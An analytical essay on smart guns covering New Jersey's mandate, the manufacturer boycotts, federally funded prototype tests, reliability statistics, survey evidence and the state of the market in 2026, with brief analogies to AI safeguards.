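The risk added by new owners could outweigh the benefit, depending on how many there are for every buyer who switches from an ordinary gun. Stevenson cites a study of deaths in Maryland and Wisconsin which found that smart guns would have prevented about 37 per cent of unintentional shootings. If so, a smart gun carries 63 per cent of an ordinary gun's risk of causing such a death. When 100 buyers choose smart guns instead of ordinary ones, they remove the risk of 37 ordinary guns. Each person who would otherwise have had no gun adds the risk of 0.63 ordinary guns. Unintentional deaths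 would therefore fall as long as there were fewer than about 59 new owners for every 100 buyers who switched.

This assumes that new owners are as careful as old ones and that nobody becomes more careless. The balance is less favourable once suicides are counted, because the lock opens for an owner who intends to shoot himself. An AI developer could face a similar objection if schools or hospitals adopted its model only because it refuses some requests.

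### The boycotts of Colt and Smith & Wesson

Colt was the first manufacturer to suffer for working on a smart gun. It had accepted a federal grant of about $500,000 in 1997, the year Weinberg introduced her bill. A New Jersey affiliate of the NRA accused the company of siding with "the antigunners" and later called for a boycott. The affiliate backed down, but one large dealer's sales of Colt products fell by 20 per cent, or $1.5 million, according to Parloff. That figure does not show how much Colt itself lost. The company shelved the project around 2000. Donald Zilkha, the investor who ran Colt, recalled high costs and little enthusiasm "from either side", and Wirsbinski mentioned technical difficulties and a lack of money.

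Smith & Wesson's trouble began with lawsuits that more than 30 cities and other local governments brought against gun makers between 1998 and 2000 to recover the cost of treating gunshot victims. The Clinton administration threatened to join them. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the White House. Among many other reforms, it promised to spend 2 per cent of its annual revenue on developing smart guns and to build the technology into all new models within 36 months.

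The NRA and NSSF denounced the company, and other gun groups called for a boycott. Sales fell sharply. Smith & Wesson temporarily shut two factories and laid off 125 of the 725 workers at its Springfield plant. It began backing away from the agreement almost at once, and the deal collapsed after George W. Bush won the presidential election that November. The following May the parent company, Tomkins, sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million plus debt, having paid $112 million for it in 1987.

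The layoffs are good evidence that the boycott hurt the company, but the agreement covered much more than smart guns, so it's impossible to say how much of the anger was about smart guns. The sale price is weaker evidence because fourteen years separated the two deals, the buyer took on debt, and the cities' lawsuits had made the whole industry a riskier investment.

New Jersey's smart gun law cannot have caused the boycott of either Colt or Smith & Wesson, because the legislature passed it in 2002, after Colt had dropped its project and Tomkins had sold Smith & Wesson. *Technologies of Violence* nonetheless presents both companies' losses as part of a backlash against the law's passage, and says that both faced bankruptcy and changed hands as a result. Investors had bought Colt out of bankruptcy in 1994, three years before the smart gun grant. The article also says that Smith & Wesson quit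 smart gun research in 2000, but Greene records $3.7 million in federal grants to the company for that research between 2000 and 2005. Gun owners did know about Weinberg's bill before it became law, so it may have contributed to the anger at Colt.

### The dealers who planned to sell the Armatix pistol

By 2014 the law was in force, and a small shop could draw national attention by stocking one pistol. Belinda Padilla, who ran Armatix's American business, had set up a shooting range at the Oak Tree Gun Club north of Los Angeles, where customers could try the iP1. On 17 February the Washington Post quoted the club's owner, James Mitchell, as saying the pistol could revolutionise the industry. Padilla told Parloff that a friend rang two or three days later to say her signs had gone. She drove over and found that someone had painted her range green.

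People still dispute whether Oak Tree ever sold the gun. Mitchell's daughter denied that the club had ever carried it, and Mitchell said someone working for Armatix had photographed it in a display case to make it look as if it was for sale. The Post's reporter replied with a photograph and more quotations from his interview. Meanwhile, gun owners had filled the forum Calguns.net with angry posts, many about the New Jersey law. An NRA spokesman denied that any of its senior national officers had contacted the club, though he would not speak for its five million members.

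Raymond's case is clearer because he described it on video the night it happened. On 1 May, shortly before he was due to start selling the iP1 at his shop in Rockville, Maryland, people learned of his plan. He received many death threats, and one caller threatened to burn down the shop, so he spent the night there. He announced that he would not sell the pistol and apologised to the people of New Jersey. Padilla also received death threats.

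The recorded harm in 2014 consists of threats and abandoned plans, with no measured fall in either dealer's sales. Despite the pressure, a Nebraska dealer who gave only his first name, Doug, began selling the iP1 online to other licensed dealers in January 2015. By then New Jersey's attorney general had ruled that the pistol would not trigger the ban, but Doug still feared for his main business and his safety.

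### What would have answered each objection

Repealing a mandate could satisfy gun owners who objected to compulsion, if they believed that legislators would not try again. Manufacturers would also have needed protection from the lawsuits that Keane described. Answering objections about reliability requires test results, and in 2013 Greene found that nobody had published data on how reliable a complete smart gun was. Police and gun owners could reasonably remain sceptical until someone did.

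The strength of the objection to smart guns' price depended partly on whether the guns were mandatory. Armatix charged $1,798 for the iP1 when many handguns sold for about $600, a price Keane called "astronomical". Ernst Mauch, the pistol's designer, replied that people could decide for themselves whether to pay more for safety. That is a fair answer while cheaper guns remain on sale, but a mandate would have added the premium to the price of any new handgun. Donald Sebastian, who oversaw smart gun research at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told WHYY that one side suspected a government plot to make guns unreliable or unaffordable, and he thought the other side perhaps secretly hoped the technology would limit how many guns people bought.

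Some opponents objected to the aim itself, fearing that smart guns would attract new gun owners. Better engineering could not answer this objection, because a cheaper and more reliable smart gun would attract more new owners. Under the 2002 law, a better lock would also have alarmed gun-rights groups by bringing the ban closer.

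## How well did smart guns work, and could their locks be defeated?

Police officers and gun owners who doubted smart guns wanted proof that they were reliable. The US Department of Justice spent at least $12.6 million over about fifteen years on research that might have provided it. According to Greene, the money paid for several working prototypes but no gun that a company sold. Engineers built locks that fit inside a pistol and recognised a user, but nobody fired the prototypes enough to learn how often the locks would fail.

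### What the federal money bought

Four developers received most of the money.

| Developer | Federal funding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colt, 1997–2000 | $0.5 million | Two pistols, too fragile for reliability tests |
| Smith & Wesson, 2000–2005 | $3.7 million | Two demonstration pistols, against a goal of 50 |
| FN Manufacturing, 2000–2006 | $2.6 million | Four pistols, three of which fired 1,500 rounds in total |
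| New Jersey Institute of Technology, 2004–2013 | $4.0 million | Grip-recognition pistols, with about 97 per cent recognition of authorised users |

Colt had already spent $1 million of its own on an earlier prototype. It had not hardened some load-bearing parts of the new guns' blocking mechanism, and those parts broke down when testers fired the guns anyway. Technicians could repair only one of the two pistols. The recognition system seemed to work well, though it took half a second instead of the quarter-second Colt wanted. The National Institute of Justice had expected to buy 20 more guns for trials at two police academies, but the trials never happened.

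Smith & Wesson struggled to fit the electronics reliably into a gun. It had more success with electronic ignition, and by 2005 it had reportedly fired more than 60,000 electronically ignited rounds from prototypes without reliability problems. Those rounds tested only the ignition and didn't show whether a gun can recognise its owner.

FN's prototypes went through the most informative tests. One pistol fired 1,000 rounds and two others fired 250 each, with no jams or broken parts. The testers checked the lock every 200 rounds. After 600 rounds, the first pistol began to fire for an unauthorised user because a screw in the grip had come loose and lodged against the actuator. The testers glued the screws in place and finished without further trouble.

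In a home, this fault could be worse than a jam because it is harder to notice. An owner knows at once when a pistol won't fire, but a pistol whose lock is stuck open fires for its owner just as a working one would. FN's testers were looking for the problem, but a parent who never hands the gun to an unauthorised person would have no reason to suspect it.

FN also reported that recognition took more than six-tenths of a second, that the gun behaved erratically if the user moved too quickly, and that force could override the pin meant to block firing. The company concluded that the design needed more engineering, and it stopped work when the funding ended.

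The New Jersey Institute of Technology received the most money, and its design needed the most further work. Its first three federally funded prototypes could fire only a single shot and had no lock, only a light that showed whether they had recognised the user. A later version had a lock but drained its 9-volt battery in about ten shots, which a redesign raised to more than 100. The institute reported that, in tests on a small group, its software accepted authorised users about 97 per cent of the time and rejected other people 98 per cent of the time. At that rate, the gun would wrongly reject its owner about once in every 33 attempts. The University of Twente's grip-recognition software missed its target of one false rejection in 10,000.

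iGun's M-2000 shotgun, which was developed with private money, had the best results. It passed a 3,000-round military test with buckshot, and the company pressed its switch 13,000 times without a fault. The only failure in iGun's own tests occurred when mud jammed the gun's ordinary moving parts. These results are encouraging, but the company ran many of the tests itself, and a shotgun has more room for electronics than a pistol does.

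### How many clean shots prove a lock reliable?

People often say that ordinary guns fail about once in 1,000 shots and military weapons closer to once in 10,000, according to PolitiFact. Kodiak Industries, a Utah company, said it expected its Intelligun, a fingerprint lock fitted to a .45 calibre pistol, to match the military rate.

Kodiak expected its lock to add about one failure per 10,000 shots. If that was right, the lock would hardly affect reliability, since a pistol that already fails 10 times in 10,000 shots would fail about 11 times. By comparison, a lock that rejected its owner 3 per cent of the time would add about 300 failures if it had to recognise the owner before every shot. Kodiak had not finished its planned tests when Greene reported its figure.

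A few lines of arithmetic show how much testing such a claim needs. If a gun fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound the rule of three. If the true failure rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

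The US Army's test procedure for handgun reliability calls for at least 6,000 rounds. Firing all of them without a failure would support a claim that a pistol fails no more than once in 2,000 rounds. Supporting Kodiak's claim would take about 30,000 rounds without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

| Test | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| FN's recognition checks | 150 | 1 in 50 |
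| California's firing test | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| FN's rounds fired, all prototypes | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| The Army's handgun test | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A test of Kodiak's claim | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

FN's pistols made no errors in their 150 recognition checks, and Greene counted this as meeting the company's goal of recognising authorised users 99.95 per cent of the time. But that goal allows only one failure in 2,000 checks, and it would take 6,000 checks without an error to show that the pistols met it. A lock that failed once in every 200 attempts would complete 150 without an error almost half the time.

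The Armatix iP1 passed California's test, which is looser than the table suggests because it allows a pistol up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds. That result contradicts the claim that smart guns fail 20 per cent of the time, but a gun that failed once in every 100 rounds, ten times the usual rate for an ordinary gun, could still pass.

Counting rounds can also overstate a lock's reliability. Most designs check the user when someone grips the gun, then stay unlocked until the user lets go. A tester who fires 6,000 rounds in strings of 15 may pick up the pistol only 400 times. Even if the lock recognizes the tester every time, the test supports a claim of no better than about one failure in 133 pickups. Someone who keeps a pistol in a bedside drawer needs it to unlock the first time they pick it up.

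The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) allow no more than one malfunction in 2,000 rounds and require six pistols to fire 10,000 rounds each. For 1,000 of each pistol's rounds, the tester has to draw the pistol from a holster and fire once. The six pistols would therefore be drawn 6,000 times in total. If every draw succeeded, that would be just enough to support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 2,000 for the lock as well as for the gun.

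The same specifications set much less demanding tests for bad conditions. After a minute in salt water and a day in a humid chamber, three pistols fire 15 rounds each. Even if all 45 shots succeed, the true failure rate after such exposure could be as high as 1 in 15. The rule of three also applies only to users like those tested. A fingerprint lock might work perfectly for most people but reject someone with worn fingertips nearly every time, and a thousand more trials by the same few testers would not reveal the problem.

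The federal government planned a test large enough to settle the question. For the National Institute of Justice's *Gun Safety Technology Challenge*, which took entries until January 2016, the Army's Aberdeen Test Center was to compare smart guns with similar guns without the locks, to separate failures of the lock from failures of the rest of the gun. In the final stage, each maker would have supplied six guns. The institute suggested firing 5,000 rounds from each, or 30,000 in all, the number needed to test a claim like Kodiak's. Testers would also have tried to defeat the locks. The institute closed the challenge without a winner and never held the firing stages, and its notice doesn't explain why.

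### A child, a thief and an owner

The rule of three assumes that failures happen at random. Someone who wants to defeat a lock looks for the conditions in which it fails, so even 30,000 rounds without a failure would reveal little about how well it resists attack. The same caution should apply to AI. If a model refuses 3,000 forbidden requests in a row, its developer can say that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind get through, but not how the model will respond to a request that someone has spent hours rewording.

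In 2017 a security researcher showed that the Armatix pistol's lock could be defeated cheaply. Armatix had earlier assured Greene that defeating the blocking mechanism would require redesigning and rebuilding part of the gun. iGun, another maker, expected nearly all tampering to leave its shotgun unable to fire, and Kodiak thought that removing its lock would take spare parts and considerable knowledge of firearms. Greene recorded these statements but tested none of them, and an attacker may find a method that the makers had not considered.

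Whether a weakness in the lock matters depends on who is holding the gun. A lock that an expert can open in minutes may still keep a six-year-old, who has no tools or plan, from firing. The greater danger is an adult's carelessness. Once a parent had entered the code on the Armatix watch, it could keep the pistol unlocked for up to eight hours, so a child could have fired the pistol if the parent took off the watch and left it beside the gun. An older child may try repeatedly to unlock a gun. Kodiak limited this risk by designing its lock to shut down after three failed attempts until the gun's administrator reset it.

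A shorter radio range reduces the chance that a gun will unlock for the wrong person, but it can also keep the owner from firing. David Fischer, a law professor, pointed out in the National Academies' *Owner-Authorized Handguns* that an owner with a ring on one hand might be unable to fire if that hand were injured. If the maker extended the range to cover both hands, an attacker who grabbed the gun could shoot the owner with it. FN tried to make changing hands easier by having its pistol wait one second after the user let go before checking again.

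A thief who gets the gun home has time and tools to defeat the lock, and may also have taken the ring or watch that unlocks it. He doesn't need to find a weakness himself if someone has already published one that works on every pistol of that model. If the method is cheap, a locked pistol is worth nearly as much to him as an ordinary one. Metal Storm, an Australian company, suggested making its electronic pistol less attractive to thieves by requiring special ammunition, which it would sell only to a limited group of customers. A thief who defeated the lock might then still have nothing to fire.

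Designing a smart gun's lock to meet police requirements can make it easier for a thief to defeat. The National Institute of Justice's specifications require a police pistol to fail armed, meaning that it can still fire if the lock fails, as the National Academy of Engineering had earlier advised. A thief may therefore only have to break the lock to use the pistol. iGun, Kodiak and Safe Gun Technology all designed their guns to fail locked, which protects better against theft but contradicts the police specifications. At the National Academies' workshop, Larry Keane, the gun industry's lawyer, asked whether a court might call a gun defective in either case.

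An owner who wants to remove the lock is the hardest person to stop, because he can already fire the gun, has as much time as he likes and can ask a gunsmith for help. He may have a sensible reason, such as a sensor that keeps rejecting him. Safe Gun Technology hoped to make removal prohibitively expensive even for professional gunsmiths. Kodiak instead supplied a key that overrode the lock, even with a dead battery. An owner with the key has less reason to remove the electronics, but anyone else who finds the key can fire the gun.

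Few people who choose to pay extra for a smart gun will want to disable its lock. A mandate would also put smart guns in the hands of buyers who never wanted the lock, so a design that works well for voluntary buyers could be much less effective under a mandate. A parent who removed the lock would also remove its protection for everyone else in the house, including children.

### The pistols on sale in 2026

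The Maryland Handgun Roster Board knows of no study newer than Greene's, so buyers of the three smart guns now on sale have to rely on demonstrations, makers' statements and state tests designed for ordinary handguns.

Biofire's pistol has the most complete record. In the demonstration where it fired for Kai Kloepfer, it also stayed locked when a reporter picked it up, according to WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition*. This shows that the lock can work, but one attempt by each person is too few to estimate a failure rate. Kloepfer told TheGunMag, a gun-rights publication, that some pre-production pistols had fired hundreds of rounds without a malfunction while others malfunctioned once per magazine. He expected the finished gun to be about as reliable as a Glock 19, a widely used ordinary pistol. Biofire was already taking orders when Biometric Update noted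 that the company had not released failure rates.

State approval doesn't show how often a smart gun recognises its owner. The minutes of the Maryland Handgun Roster Board (2024) record that a state police examiner found a sample of the Biofire pistol functional, and that the board then asked for third-party test results, if any existed. In Massachusetts the pistol passed the standard laboratory tests, including drop tests, which check only whether a pistol fires when dropped. GOAL's *Notes on the Firearm Control Advisory Board Meeting for February 14, 2025* (2025), written for a gun owners' group, observed that the state's approval process had not anticipated a biometric gun.

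Lodestar's demonstration before a 2022 trade show failed, according to NSSF, which also mentions "hacked and failing test runs" in the technology's history. Lodestar has since changed its design, so that failure is weak evidence about the LNK9, the pistol it sells now. The LNK9 has separate fingerprint sensors for the left and right hands. Lodestar recommends charging it every day, although the owner can switch on a "deep sleep" mode that extends battery life to five days. Such short battery life is a serious drawback in a gun that may sit untouched for months. Kodiak had promised about a year between charges, and iGun designed its shotgun's battery to last ten years.

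Free State Firearms announced in April 2026 that a Texas sheriff's office was using its Sentry pistol while transporting prisoners, a job in which someone might well grab an officer's gun. The Maryland board judged that basic radio technology like that in the Sentry's ring does not tie a gun firmly to one person.

The board thought each pistol suited only a narrow range of uses. It considered Biofire's and Lodestar's guns possible choices for home defence but not for police duty, and the Sentry suitable for carrying but not for home defence. An owner who wanted smart guns for both carrying and home defence might therefore buy two, which the board noted could increase gun sales. It also worried that batteries can fail or catch fire, and that tampering with electronic controls might bypass the lock or even make a pistol fully automatic. It concluded that no smart gun had yet provided a "proven,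 broadly reliable, dependable, and operational platform". The board commissions no tests, so this means only that it had not seen proof, and one of the guns could still be very good.

The board's members also worried about a false sense of security. Biofire markets its pistol as one that people can leave out in a living room, and the board could not see how that would comply with Maryland's rules on safe storage. The effect on safety depends on how the buyer would otherwise have stored a gun. Someone who would have kept an ordinary pistol loaded in a drawer is probably better off with Biofire's, but a buyer who leaves it out instead of locking a pistol in a safe is relying on a lock that needs a battery, which the safe did not, and that has no published failure rate.

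## Did the mandate cause the market to fail?

New Jersey's ban was in force for more than sixteen years, and in that time almost nobody in the United States bought a smart gun. Critics blamed the law, and by January 2016 some supporters of the technology did too, calling it a "poison pill", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016). The law did make smart guns harder to sell in 2014, but it is much less certain that many people would have bought them without it.

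### Evidence that the law did harm

In 2014, a dealer in California and another in Maryland planned to stock the Armatix iP1, but boycotts and death threats stopped both within days. Many of the protesters cited the New Jersey law, as Parloff reported in *Smart gun leader is in chapter-11 style restructuring* (2015). This is the best evidence against the law because the protesters gave their reason at the time. Gun groups had opposed smart guns earlier, so some people would probably have complained anyway. But without the law's trigger, selling the pistol in Maryland would not have affected gun buyers in New Jersey.

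Kai Kloepfer has not submitted Biofire's pistol to New Jersey's commission because, according to Biometric Update, he does not want to trigger the requirement that dealers stock smart guns. *Technologies of Violence* infers that he thought the extra sales were not worth the risk of a backlash. If so, the fear of being linked to a mandate has outlasted the ban. However, that fear has not stopped Biofire from selling its pistol elsewhere, and a company that wants gun owners as customers has a commercial reason to oppose mandates in public.

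For years, the Maryland Handgun Roster Board had little or nothing new to describe in its annual reports. It noticed a change only in the past few years, at roughly the time New Jersey repealed its ban. The board took the timing as evidence for Biofire's view that mandates hold the technology back, an argument the company had offered the board unprompted.

New Jersey repealed the ban in July 2019, but Biofire did not begin taking orders until April 2023 and announced its first deliveries on 6 August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Kloepfer had been working on the idea long before the repeal. He won a $50,000 grant for a fingerprint pistol in 2014, and a photograph in KUNC's *Very Few Gun Owners Want To Buy A Smart Gun* shows him displaying one at a trade fair in January 2019. Armatix and Kodiak also developed their pistols while the ban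 was pending. The law evidently did not stop inventors from building smart guns, though it may have made them harder to finance or to get into shops.

### The companies that stopped

Colt dropped its smart gun project around 2000, more than two years before New Jersey's governor signed the 2002 law. The law therefore can't have caused that decision, though fear of Loretta Weinberg's earlier bill might have contributed. Quartz's *What Obama means when he says the NRA has blocked “smart gun” technology* traces the anger at Colt to an article in which its chief executive, whom the company later dropped too, called for a pistol that would fire only near its user's bracelet. The same article made a proposal affecting all gun owners, which the NRA opposed, so the smart gun was not the only cause of the anger.

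iGun's shotgun is a more useful case, because New Jersey's ban covered only handguns and selling a smart shotgun could not have triggered it. iGun was a subsidiary of the Mossberg Group, an established maker of rifles and shotguns, and in 1998 it had enough parts to assemble 50 guns. It hired a marketing firm to telephone people and hold consumer panels around the country. According to Greene, people liked the concept but few wanted to own one. The company shelved the project to wait for demand to change, and the only people who ended up with the shotgun were a few of those who had developed it.

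The date of iGun's decision is uncertain. *Technologies of Violence* puts it no later than 2002, but Greene, writing in 2013, dates the market research to only "several years ago" and says iGun was still studying biometrics in 2002. If the research came after the law, the controversy over handguns might also have put off some shotgun buyers. Even so, iGun's explanation was weak demand for a gun that the law did not cover.

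Colt stopped smart gun research in 2000, but Smith & Wesson continued for about two years after New Jersey passed its law, and FN Manufacturing for nearly four. Greene's grant figures and a federal audit both contradict the statement in *Technologies of Violence* that Smith & Wesson quit in 2000. The audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *Office of Justice Programs Technology Grant to Smith and Wesson, Inc* (2005), covers $3,082,477 that the government awarded the company for this research between May 2000 and December 2004.

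These dates count against the article's claim that the backlash to the law scared established manufacturers out of the business. If the law had scared Smith & Wesson and FN, they would have had good reason to stop in 2003. But both were spending federal money, and FN stopped when its grant ended. A company may do research at public expense without intending to sell the result, so the law could still have affected what the two companies planned to do next.

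### Armatix before and after the boycotts

Armatix was losing money before any American dealer offered its pistol, the iP1. Parloff found that its last public accounts, for 2012, appeared to show a loss of €3 million that year and €11 million the year before. The company had told Greene that it was already selling the pistol in Europe and Asia, where New Jersey's law had no force. These losses left Armatix unable to wait out a long boycott, but they don't prove that the iP1 would have failed in the United States. New companies often lose money while they develop a product, and far fewer Europeans than Americans buy pistols for self-defence.

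New Jersey's attorney general removed the threat in November 2014, when he found that the iP1 did not qualify as a smart gun. The Nebraska dealer who began offering the pistol two months later told Parloff he had sold some but wouldn't give a number. (The Maryland board believes that Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States, but it says so only to the best of its knowledge.)

If fear of the ban had been the main obstacle, sales should have picked up after the attorney general's ruling. There is no sign that they did, although four months is a short trial, the dealer still feared for his safety, and many customers may not have heard of the ruling. The pistol also had ordinary commercial weaknesses. It was expensive, and it fired .22 calibre ammunition, which some gun owners consider too weak for self-defence.

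On 20 April 2015 Ernst Mauch, the iP1's designer, abruptly left Armatix. A month later the company confirmed that it had entered restructuring proceedings in Germany, which it said were not an insolvency. The custodian overseeing its finances refused to pay for a planned trip to show the pistol to police in New Rochelle, New York. A security researcher defeated the iP1's lock two years later, in 2017, so that demonstration cannot explain these troubles, though it may have ended any remaining chance of recovery.

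### What the surveys asked

The gun industry and its critics have both used surveys to argue about whether people want smart guns, and the results look very inconsistent. In October 2013 a polling firm telephoned about 1,200 adults for the industry's trade group, the NSSF. *Americans Doubt Reliability of 'Smart Guns'*, published by the NSSF, reported that 14 per cent were very or somewhat likely to buy a smart gun. In January 2016 Julia Wolfson and colleagues published a survey in which 59 per cent of Americans were willing to buy one. Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues published a survey of gun owners in 2019. The Trace reported that 19 per cent of them were likely to pay $300 extra for the technology.

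| Survey | Respondents | What they had to consider | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSSF, 2013 | About 1,200 adults, by telephone | How likely they were to buy a gun with smart gun technology | 14% |
| Wolfson and colleagues, 2016 | 3,949 adults, online | If they were buying a new handgun, how willing they would be to buy a "childproof" one | 59% (43% of gun owners) |
| Crifasi and colleagues, 2019 | 1,444 gun owners, online | How likely they were to pay $300 more than for an ordinary gun | 19% |

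Much of the gap between 14 and 59 per cent comes from a condition in Wolfson's question, which began, "If you were to purchase a new handgun" (The Trace, 2016). Someone who would never own a gun could still answer yes to it, but would have to answer no to the industry's question, which had no such condition. Suppose only 30 per cent of adults would consider buying any gun. Then 14 per cent of all adults would be nearly half of the possible buyers, close to Wolfson's 43 per cent for gun owners.

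Both questions were also leading. NSSF's *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016) objected to the word "childproof", pointing out that even medicine bottle caps are only child-resistant. The objection is fair, since few people would say they prefer a gun that a child can fire. The industry's pollsters told respondents that smart guns would depend on battery power before asking whether the guns would be reliable, and 74 per cent said they would not be. NSSF's other main objection was that people who answer online surveys are comfortable with technology. This may have raised Wolfson's figure somewhat, but Crifasi's survey was also online and found much less interest.

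Crifasi's result is the most useful to someone thinking of selling smart guns, because gun owners make most gun purchases and buyers have to pay the price. Her team ran the survey in 2016, the year Wolfson's survey appeared, so a change in public opinion probably doesn't explain the fall from 43 to 19 per cent among gun owners. The $300 is a more likely reason. The Trace described Crifasi's survey as the first to ask about price, though NSSF says most people in its own 2013 poll would have paid nothing extra.

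In Crifasi's survey, 79 per cent of gun owners thought shops should offer smart guns alongside ordinary ones, which is roughly what New Jersey eventually required. But most of those who approved did not want to buy one themselves.

All three surveys took place while New Jersey's ban was pending, so none measured demand in the absence of the mandate. Some gun owners may have said no because they associated smart guns with confiscation. Survey answers are also a poor predictor of purchases. *Technologies of Violence* cites the rise in the share of Americans interested in buying an electric car, from 31 per cent in 2015 to 71 per cent in 2020, as a sign that attitudes to a technology can change. But according to the headline of its source for the 2020 figure, very few people were actually buying them.

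Weak demand doesn't fully explain the market's failure either. Parloff estimated earlier in Fortune that Americans spend about $8 billion a year on guns, so a company that captured 1 per cent of the market would take in $80 million. That might not interest a large manufacturer, but it would be plenty for a new one.

### Why careful owners are the likeliest buyers

Crifasi's team also found that gun owners who already stored their guns safely were 50 per cent more likely than others to be interested in buying a smart gun. A parent who worries that a child will find a pistol has a reason to buy a safe and to pay for a built-in lock. Someone who keeps a loaded pistol in an unlocked drawer may not worry much about children, or may fear that any lock would slow them down in an emergency.

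Smart guns would therefore go disproportionately to homes where they would prevent the fewest deaths. KUNC reported that fewer than half of gun owners store all their guns safely, so for a rough estimate, suppose that 450 of 1,000 owners are careful and 550 are careless. If 19 per cent of the 1,000 buy a smart gun, and careful owners buy at one and a half times the rate of careless ones, the buyers would be about 105 careful owners and 85 careless ones. If both groups bought at the same rate, about 105 careless owners would buy one.

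Even if every preventable death involved a carelessly stored gun, the uneven interest would reduce the benefit by only about a fifth. The other 465 careless owners, who would keep their ordinary guns, would limit the benefit much more. An optional AI safeguard could have the same weakness if the customers who chose it were the least likely to misuse a model.

The calculation still overstates the benefit of smart guns, because it assumes that each buyer replaces every gun in the house. *Technologies of Violence* cites a study that found American gun owners had an average of 4.9 guns each in 2015, and a gun can last for decades. Buying one smart pistol does little to protect a child who can still get an old revolver from a drawer. Crifasi said it would take "a huge amount of time" for smart guns to spread through the market, and she preferred to encourage safe storage.

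The best argument for a mandate is that, in theory, it would also have reached careless buyers. New Jersey's mandate would have reached them only when they bought another handgun from a dealer, and some might then have removed the lock.

### Who would have paid for development?

Gun making is a small industry with low margins, and it has not needed much investment. Parloff noted that the most popular pistols are variants of a 1911 design, and that the two largest American handgun makers, Sturm, Ruger and Smith & Wesson, had annual sales of only $544 million and $627 million. Neither could easily afford years of research into electronics that might never sell. The National Academies called the money spent on smart guns up to 2005 modest for such a difficult engineering problem.

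*Technologies of Violence* describes several other reasons why new companies had trouble raising money. Many investment funds refuse to invest in weapons, and the assets covered by such policies grew from $74 billion in 2012 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2018. Venture capitalists, who fund new companies in the hope of selling their stakes at a large profit, usually prefer software because it costs little to copy once written. A pistol maker has to pay for prototypes, testing and a factory.

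Venture capitalists also want to know who might eventually buy the company. The obvious buyers were the established gun makers, which had mostly lost interest. Smith & Wesson said, "We are a manufacturing company, not a technology company." The mandate may have done indirect harm, because a gun maker that feared another boycott would be reluctant to buy a smart gun company. But the boycotts that hurt Colt and Smith & Wesson came before the law.

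Wealthy supporters of gun control might have invested in smart guns, but few did. A San Francisco philanthropist suggested that they were uncomfortable investing in a weapon, even a safer one. Some campaigners had made a similar objection years before. In 2000, Josh Sugarmann of the Violence Policy Center thought that a safer gun was still one more gun, according to WVTF's *Gun lovers and critics agree they're not sold on smart guns* (2016).

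In November 2022, Biofire raised $14 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund, after one venture capitalist had called smart gun technology "uninvestable". The sum was more than the Justice Department had spent on smart gun research in fifteen years. The investment came three years after New Jersey repealed its ban, which fits the Maryland board's account, but nobody has shown that the repeal persuaded the investors.

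Patents encourage inventors to invest by barring competitors from using an invention for twenty years, but they also let inventors charge more, and price was one of gun owners' main worries. Under the mandate, buyers in New Jersey could not have avoided the higher price by choosing an ordinary pistol.

*Technologies of Violence* compares smart guns with school security equipment, such as cameras that detect guns and bulletproof doors. Governments have spent more than $1 billion on this equipment, and its market is now worth $2.7 billion a year. The equipment may not make schools safer, but companies developed it because buyers were ready to pay. New Jersey offered smart gun makers only the prospect of customers who would later be forced to buy. A campaign led by Rabbi Joel Mosbacher, who helped organise the fair that Armatix missed, tried to recruit buyers. It wanted police and military forces,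 which by its count bought 40 per cent of the guns sold in the country, to use their purchasing power to press manufacturers for safer guns.

### The lawsuits gun makers don't face

Most American manufacturers have a legal reason to make their products safer, because injured people may sue them and the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission may order a recall. Gun makers face much less legal pressure. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits over the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. People can still sue over a design defect, such as a pistol that goes off by itself, but courts generally don't accept the lack of a safety feature as a defect. Another federal statute bars the commission from regulating guns.

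Because of the second exemption, the commission can act against a faulty fingerprint lock on a gun safe but has no power over the gun inside, and so presumably none over a faulty fingerprint lock built into a pistol. It announced a recall of more than 60,000 gun safes with fingerprint locks after a 12-year-old opened one and died by firing the gun inside. It had 39 reports of the locks opening for unauthorized people.

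Lawsuits probably encouraged some early work on smart guns. Smith & Wesson promised to develop them in March 2000, when dozens of cities were suing the industry. Congress later removed much of that pressure, so a gun maker could ignore the technology with little fear of a verdict against it. But Colt had abandoned its smart gun while the cities' lawsuits were still going on, so the threat of liability was not enough by itself. That threat could also discourage companies from selling smart guns, if the industry's lawyer was right that selling one would invite lawsuits over a company's ordinary guns.

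### The market in 2026

All three smart guns on sale in June 2026 came from small companies. The Maryland board gives prices of $994.99 for Lodestar's LNK9, $1,499 and up for Biofire's pistol, and $1,895 to $3,495 for Free State Firearms' Sentry. If an ordinary pistol still costs about $600, as many did in 2015, even the cheapest smart gun carries a premium of nearly $400. Only 19 per cent of gun owners in Crifasi's survey were likely to pay $300.

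Biofire and Lodestar sell through their own websites, and Free State Firearms sells through a few dealers. None has disclosed its sales. Biometric Update reported that Biofire claimed thousands of customers but would not give a number. If Biofire had sold 5,000 pistols at the base price, it would have taken in about $7.5 million in total, less than a thousandth of what Americans spend on guns in a year.

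No large manufacturer has announced plans for a smart gun. Colt, Remington and FN have all said they were working on the technology. The board, of which Crifasi is now a member, believes that none of them still is, and it does not expect smart guns to become widely available soon. If New Jersey's ban had been the main obstacle for the large companies, at least one might have returned in the seven years since the repeal. They may still fear a boycott or another state's mandate, but small profits and unproven demand would also explain their absence.

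### One law and nothing to compare it with

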